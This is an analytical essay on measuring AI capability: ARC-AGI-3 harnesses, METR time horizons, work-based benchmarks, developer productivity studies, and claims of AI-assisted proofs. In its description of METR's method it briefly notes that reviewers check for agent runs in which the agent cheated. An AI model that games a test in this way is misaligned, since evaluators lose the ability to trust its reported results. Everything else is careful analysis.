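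ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Press reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two models released within a few months of each other.

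Comparisons with people are less straightforward. Human players remember their recent thoughts, and the Provider Adapter gives the model a similar memory. The Standard harness makes the model rely on notes, whereas ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

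### What a perfect score leaves open

Other companies' models have since caught up with Astra. ARC Prize lists these results from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |

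The list doesn't separate ARC-AGI-3 scores by harness, so these figures may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Differences in harness could also explain part of the gap between the top four models and the other two. ARC Prize noticed that the best models play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game functions, so a modest improvement in working out the rules could also raise the score sharply and widen the gap.

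Another possibility is that the leading companies trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize tried to prevent such training from helping by making the private games unlike the public ones. But its post on Astra doesn't address what the model was trained on, which Chollet's argument depends on. If OpenAI generated thousands of similar games for Astra to practice on, its score would partly reflect that practice rather than an ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

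ARC Prize says Astra has made meaningful progress towards generalisation but, unlike some in the industry, doesn't claim that it is AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, which real problems often lack. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so no single score could settle whether Astra is AGI.

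Early user complaints about GPT-6.2 are another reason for caution. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, users said the model repeated steps in loops and interrupted long tasks with odd questions. The model also did no better than GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding ability. The complaints are anecdotal, and TecStudio got them from another website, but they concern long tasks, which a test of short games does not cover.

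ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether a system can combine abilities than a set of separate tests, because a player has to explore, work out the rules, choose a goal and plan within one game. It provides little evidence of how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, since all the games share a format, and it doesn't test whether a system can do several tasks at once, since the game changes only when the player moves.

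### Learning that lasts

What a player learns in one ARC-AGI-3 game need not help in the next. The human testers spent a median of 7.4 minutes per attempt, whereas people at work build up knowledge over months.

Suppose a customer tells an AI assistant to send invoices in euros. The instruction may stay in the context window, where it has an effect until the conversation ends or the software removes old text. The assistant could also write it in a file and read the file in later conversations, which works if it records the right thing and looks it up when needed. Or the developer could train the preference into the model's weights. The model would then need no reminder, but the training might also change its behaviour elsewhere, for example by making it bill other customers in euros. Continual learning means adding knowledge or skills over time in this way without losing earlier ones.

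In the harness experiments, OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games by letting the model keep more of what it had already worked out, without changing its weights. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on its context window.

During its games, Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand it had invented for recording positions, rules and plans. One note listed which points on the screen operated which parts of a mechanism. When ARC Prize let it run code in a different harness, Astra wrote a program to find its way through the maze in tu93. It then added programs for the combat rules and the moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

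One model can also benefit from notes written by another. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment at the software company Agno in which an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 out of 100 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This result is weaker evidence of learning than of knowledge transfer, because a player with a manual has much less to discover. It also doesn't show whether the manuals would help with a new game.

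Developers have changed models' weights mainly to solve the older puzzles. Test-time training adjusts a model's weights using the examples in the test puzzles before it answers. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 competition. A year later, a team from Nvidia won with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using test-time training and artificially generated puzzles on a model with 4 billion weights. These results show that a small model can adapt its weights to unfamiliar puzzles, but not that it can keep learning from one task to the next without losing older skills.

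Lasting learning may be the main ability that AI still lacks. One reason to think so is GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. *ARC-AGI-3* offers another reason. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and there is an exact way to check their answers. Developers therefore have to collect data and build checks for each new field, whereas a person can learn an unfamiliar job by doing it. The paper predates Astra, whose results weaken the claim for small, self-contained games but not for whole occupations.

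Notes may be a poor substitute for that kind of learning. After six months, an accountant can easily write down that a certain supplier always invoices late. She has probably also become quicker at noticing when a set of accounts looks wrong, but she may not be able to explain how she does it. A model that starts every conversation with the same weights can read her notes, but it hasn't had her practice. As the notes grow, the model also has to find the relevant ones or read them all, and OpenAI says that a fuller context window can slightly impair performance.

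But an apparent inability to learn may be a fault in the harness. Sol seemed hardly able to learn the games until OpenAI stopped discarding its reasoning. Notes also have practical advantages over changes to the weights, since people can read and correct them, many copies of a model can share them, and adding one doesn't risk damaging an unrelated skill. ARC Prize expects the most general ideas from harness research to end up inside commercial models, as happened when prompting models to reason step by step led to OpenAI's o1.

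The disagreement is largely about whether a system can write down what it learns from experience. The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game fit into a short manual, so these games suit systems that keep notes. A harder test would give people and AI systems the same unfamiliar job for several months, allow the systems unlimited notes, and compare how much each improved.

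## Tests on professional work and long tasks

Several groups now test AI systems on complete pieces of professional work that take a person hours or days. Such work is a good test of whether a system can combine different cognitive abilities, because a single assignment can require reading, planning, calculation, use of software and judgement.

A restaurant owner might ask a freelancer which of two suppliers is cheaper. The freelancer has to read both contracts, enter last year's orders in a spreadsheet, notice that one price excludes delivery, and decide whether to ask about the delivery charge or estimate it. An AI system might do well on separate tests of reading, arithmetic and planning but still recommend the wrong supplier because it read about the delivery charge but left it out of the spreadsheet.

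### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR rates tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR researchers proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

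1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
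3. An agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the task's length. If t is the length, h the 50% horizon and b a number that sets how steeply success falls, the predicted chance of success is

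p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, b would be about 0.83. The curve would then predict success on 91% of one-hour tasks and 32% of 40-hour tasks, and it would reach 99% only for tasks of less than four minutes. The four-minute figure is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks to measure. Still, it shows how much the model's apparent ability depends on the success rate quoted.

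The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success rate also varies between tasks near the 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

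METR also requires that a long task be hard to split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This requirement makes the horizon much more relevant to integration than a long list of unrelated questions.

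### Why the highest values are uncertain

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind its chart. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. Once a model can do nearly all the shorter tasks, a handful of long ones determine where its curve crosses 50%. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Cotra also points out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

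The statistical method also affects estimates more near the top of the scale. In March 2026, METR reported that it had corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models.

The human times may be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors know less about the context than people who do similar work every day. But METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could become 7 or 37 hours. The estimated growth rate was much more stable.

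The time a task takes people, even when measured accurately, is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

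METR published newer measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

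### How small errors accumulate

Long tasks require very high reliability at each step because errors accumulate. The table shows an agent's chance of finishing without an error, assuming its errors are independent.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 78% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would finish a 250-step job without an error only about one time in twelve. To succeed half the time, it would need to get about 99.7% of steps right.

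Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. If the agent in the middle row corrected nine out of ten of its errors before they did any harm, only one step in a thousand would leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing the 250-step job would rise from 8% to 78%. On a long job, checking can therefore help as much as a large improvement in skill at each step.

Random slips probably don't explain all failures on long tasks. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours made uncorrected errors at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about 3 hours, which suggests that some fairly short tasks contain something the model can't do at all, as did the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

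### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

Tasks with hundreds of steps are now common in tests of computer use. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on workflows in desktop programs and on 31 imitation websites. Agents take an average of more than 250 steps per workflow, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version of the test. The new version has 108 tasks, and people need a median of about 1.6 hours for each, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). That time indicates how long the work is, but not how many people would complete it correctly.

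*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists four areas where agents fail on OSWorld 2.0: tracking constraints, handling intermediate information, dealing with hidden state, and verifying the result. For example, an agent might find a customer's reference number in an email and enter a different one in a form twenty minutes later.

Researchers report two scores for this test. The partial score is the average credit over all tasks, while the binary score counts only tasks with full credit. An agent that gets 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% on four tasks has a partial score of 80% but a binary score of 25%. The partial score is the better measure of progress because it rises as agents get further through each task, but the binary score is closer to what a user needs when a nearly correct result is no use, as with a tax form.

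Even scores of the same type may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses a subset of 82 tasks that work offline and counts one of them as zero because its setup failed. *LongHorizon-Harness* uses all 108 tasks from an earlier release. Its agent can type commands as well as click, whereas most official results rely on clicking and typing in the visible interface.

*Agents' Last Exam* also reports both types of score, on a much wider range of work. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed it with more than 250 industry experts to cover non-physical industries. Snorkel AI, a company that supports the project, says in an article also titled *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) that each task is a real project that an expert has already finished. The agent works on a computer with the relevant professional software, and graders compare the files it produces with a reference it can't see. Most of this grading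 is automatic, sometimes with an AI judge. At least one person has therefore done each job, but we can't tell from this how often another professional would pass the same grader.

In June 2026 Snorkel AI reported that leading models fully passed less than 1% of the hardest group of tasks on average. Its leaderboard now gives these overall results for the top three systems:

| Model | Tasks passed | Average score | Estimated cost of the run |
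|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | $1,340 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% | $1,100 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | 56.5% | $318 |

The June figure covers only the hardest tasks, so the difference doesn't measure progress since then. If a pass requires full marks, Opus 5.5 earned about 40% of the credit on average on tasks it failed. It often did a substantial part of the work, but someone would have had to find which part was wrong.

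### Expert preference and client acceptance

The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter human standard. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance assignments, including architecture, graphic design, animation, data analysis and web apps. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* says the benchmark has 240 projects, which together are worth more than $140,000 and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI.

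Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the one a paid professional produced. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a paying client. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement.

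The best agent at launch had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that within eight months Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Evaluators graded only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but its rate would be 14.6% even if it had failed the rest. Companies have since released stronger models, so the best systems of late 2026 would probably score above 16.1%.

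AI systems look much more capable on OpenAI's GDPval. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. People who work in these occupations wrote the 1,320 tasks, and experts then say which output they prefer and why, according to a project summary also titled *GDPval*. At launch, the experts rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than a human professional's on nearly half of the 220 public tasks, The Decoder reported. A competitor's model came first, so OpenAI probably didn't design the test to favour its own models.

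The way people grade the work explains part of the difference. An expert comparing two reports may prefer the better-organised one even if it contains a wrong total, but a client who needs that total would reject it. If experts preferred an AI's report to a person's in five cases out of ten, but four of those five AI reports contained an error that made them unusable, the AI would score 50% on preference. It would score at most 10% on acceptance if the client also rejected the five reports that lost. Formatting may have contributed to such preferences, since OpenAI said that Claude stood out for its appearance and layout, while GPT-5 was better at accuracy.

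But the two tests also cover different kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index includes 3D models, audio and video, which are difficult for a system that works mainly with text. Researchers would have to grade the same deliverables both ways to isolate the effect of grading.

Comparisons between models are even weaker evidence of whether the work is usable. The latest GDPval results come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, which lets models use tools and ranks them on the Elo scale used for chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857. On the standard Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would win about 51% of comparisons between the two. These numbers don't show how often a model matches a professional, so they can't be compared with the "nearly half" from 2025. The Remote Labor Index has an Elo ranking too. If two agents make unusable videos, one still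 wins the comparison, even though the automation rate for both is zero.

### Research without an answer key

Some professional work is hard to grade even with a finished example, because good answers may differ. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers and asked those papers' authors to review the results. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have found the answers online or memorised them in training. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table differs from the data a model expects.

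An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments, and access to the web. It did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced formatted papers. People had to fix one bug in the harness. They also extended the original deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

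The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had tried, but gave them up after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. For the question about personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. For the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal would work, a conclusion the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

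The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults the human reviewers later criticised. None of the roughly fifteen rounds of self-review ended in acceptance, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. This looks like a failure to integrate abilities, because the agents could run experiments and obtain valid criticism but didn't use the criticism to design better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the underlying problem is creativity, judgement, or a tendency to stick to an early conclusion.

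Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, most of the failures recurred. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

METR found a similar weakness in its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

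### What work tests leave out

Test designers tend to choose tasks they can grade. METR's main set consists of tasks that a program can score, and *Agents' Last Exam* requires verifiable outcomes. Developers also train models most successfully on tasks where a program can check the answer, so the tests may concentrate on the work models are best trained to do. METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

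OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, estimates how often agents succeeded at real tasks inside the company. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. By comparison, Mythos Preview succeeded about 80% of the time on METR's three-hour tasks. Success rates in OpenAI's data also varied by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

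Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Part of this large gap may come from how OpenAI and METR count hours. An OpenAI researcher who knows the company's code can do more in three hours than METR's contractors, who start without that knowledge, so a "three-hour task" at OpenAI may involve more work.

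Most of these tests also include complete written instructions. METR compares its tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do with little background, and the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects have clear briefs. The restaurant owner's question about suppliers is less complete than it looks. She may be planning to drop fish from the menu in spring, which would change the answer. An employee would probably know that or think to ask.

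In the original GDPval, models had one attempt at each task and could not revise it after feedback. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who can give the agent information or permission. In the tests for *LongHorizon-Harness*, the same model acted as the agent, the simulated user and part of the grading system. A real manager might take two days to reply, contradict a colleague, or change the request halfway through the work. The agent would then have to decide what to do while waiting and which earlier results it could still use.

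## What deployed systems have done

Tests of professional work use written instructions and a fixed grading method. In deployment, people give AI systems vague requests and old code, and then have to rely on the output. Records of this use can show whether an ability carries over to real conditions. But they rarely include a control group of similar people doing the same work without AI, so something else may explain a gain. Many of these records also come from companies that sell AI or advise others on using it.

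### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the company's software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

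Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. These counts include unmerged pull requests. Other changes at the company could have contributed to the increase, so it isn't an estimate of AI's effect.

To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then adjusted for the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while colleagues without it go from 20 to 24. Her output grew by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or a factor of 1.25.

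The main estimate was 1.46 at April 2026 levels of AI use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with further use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, estimated average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the keenest may have changed other habits in the same month.

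The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

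Colleagues couldn't keep up with reviewing the code. The share of pull requests with a human reviewer fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly, although many defects never lead to a revert.

By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. But the study measures people working with AI, so it does not show that AI is as good as the people using it. He and his colleagues regard this company as unusually favourable to AI because it did not limit use of the tools, so other companies would probably gain less.

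### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a larger study, tracked software through more of the steps between writing code and reaching users. It examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to have adopted AI by the same date may have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

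| Output | Compared with matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity refers to commits. Releases, the versions that developers package for users, rose by 30%.

The gain shrinks because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, with 50 spent writing code and 50 spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the feature takes 55 hours, so the team can finish about 1.8 times as many features. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could only double its output. Anthropic has reported that human code review has become the constraint in its own work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic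 says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Demirer and colleagues describe this more exactly by treating software production as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the one before with human or AI effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and effort at the next stage stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

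Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier one, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily extra code can replace effort on reviewing or releasing it. They estimate σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ were 0.5, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. The formula doesn't account for developers being able to move some of the time they save to the later stages.

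In four app and software marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps, but no increase in their total use during the first three months after launch. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The results fit either explanation, and the study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use.

The gap between commits and releases is weak evidence about what AI can do. People may still be in charge of review because AI does it badly, or because nobody has let AI do it yet. The company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its review to AI within months, so at least part of the bottleneck comes from how firms organise the work.

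### Adoption and profits

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations' use of AI in May and June 2026. At organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

Agent use grew at large organisations, but the share of all respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI did not. It was 37%, compared with 39% in McKinsey's previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). This measure can miss some progress, such as AI's contribution growing from 1% to 4% of an organisation's profit. But the share of respondents who reported both a contribution of at least 5% and significant value from AI also stayed at about 6%.

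These answers are opinions about profit rather than audited accounts, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Profit is also an indirect measure of ability, because an AI system might do a job well but cost too much to run, or competition might force companies to pass the savings on to customers.

Employment surveys also indicate how far AI can replace people. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. Those answers better fit a tool that helps with many parts of a job than one that does whole jobs.

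### The research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. In September 2026 it said that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February.

The figure depends on the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured part was at AL5.

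So "leads" means less than it would if Anthropic were describing an employee. Someone who leads a research project usually helps decide what the project is for, but a task can count as AL4 even if a person sets the goal and checks the result.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic produced the ratings. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the ratings.

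A second copy of Claude may have the same blind spots as the first, so it is not an independent judge. Documents could also leave out some of the human contribution. If two researchers solve a problem over lunch and one then gives Claude a short prompt, the record may look as though Claude did nearly everything. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Outside reviewers could check the result by rating a random sample of the same tasks.

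A scale with thresholds can also exaggerate the speed of a change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4 by August. The rise from 1% to 26% is probably too large to be only a rating error, but it does not mean that Claude became 26 times as capable. It also doesn't show how much this work speeds up the development of AI.

The same disclosure shows that whole systems now routinely do many tasks at once, though single copies of a model do not. Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at any one time.

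### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Some of the most impressive results from deployed AI are in mathematics. These are reports of individual cases, so they can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points govern how the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is wrong by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, it limits how large such errors can get, however far mathematicians count.

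On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He published a four-page note and a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the release has about 175,000 source files. There is no version of the proof for people to read, and Alpöge wrote that his attempt at one passed 250,000 pages.

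If Lean accepts a proof, each step follows from the ones before. Experts still have to confirm that the final theorem is Riemann's and that the code contains no hidden assumptions. For example, if the code defines Riemann's function incorrectly, the result could be a valid proof of something else. Experts can check this without following the whole argument, because they mostly need to examine the final statement and the definitions behind it.

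By 21 November, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had run the check on his own computer. He told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had seen at least three verifications by other professional mathematicians. This is strong early support from outside Anthropic, but not general acceptance. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it awards its $1 million prize for a proof. On 20 November it still listed the problem as unsolved.

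Who contributed what is much harder to verify. Alpöge says that he had been preparing for the problem since his student days and steered the work towards the right setting, and that Claude then supplied the decisive step, a long chain of what number theorists call theta lifts. These replace a quantity that the classic argument uses in a related, easier problem but that is hard to find for ordinary whole numbers. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem* (2026) also reports a timeline of the work from 6 October to 16 November, which Alpöge says Claude compiled.

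A computer can check the proof but not that account. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he published his note the day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. He didn't say in the note which version of Claude he used. Sutherland adds that the proof builds on the work of many earlier mathematicians.

If both the proof and Alpöge's account hold up, Claude contributed an idea that specialists had missed for more than 150 years. That would be far above human level on one problem. It would not show that Claude could have chosen the approach alone, and a single success can't establish whether Claude succeeds in one of every two attempts at famous problems or one in two thousand.

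Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because the proof checker Lean can reject a wrong step immediately. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended AI research had no such check, and they abandoned good ideas after weak experiments.

### OpenAI's claim about fluid flow

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow and one of the Clay Institute's seven prize problems. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Many people consider the result credible, but it has no formal recognition yet.

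The dispute here is about where the ideas came from. OpenAI said it took up the problem after hearing that other researchers were close to a solution. Alpöge had been working on it with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, using Claude and OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. Buckmaster said OpenAI reached its answer by the same route he and Alpöge had been following. Some critics also accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which OpenAI strongly denies.

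If Buckmaster is right about the route, OpenAI's agents may still have done difficult work to complete it, but the result would be much weaker evidence that AI can choose a promising approach. A correct proof would not show who first had the idea.

### LeCun's objection about driving

On 22 November Elon Musk responded to a post about the Riemann hypothesis by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. He named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied that there are still no level 5 cars, meaning cars that can drive themselves in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while developers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without any training.

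LeCun's post makes one claim about what machines can do and another about how quickly they learn. NDTV (2026) quotes an X user who rejected the first, saying that "superhuman" self-driving cars already carry paying customers. A driverless taxi shows that a machine can drive without a person at the wheel on the roads where it operates. Level 5 is more demanding because it allows no limits on place or weather. The user gave no evidence for "superhuman". To test that, researchers would have to compare the taxis' crashes per mile with those of human drivers on the same roads, and count how often remote staff had to help.

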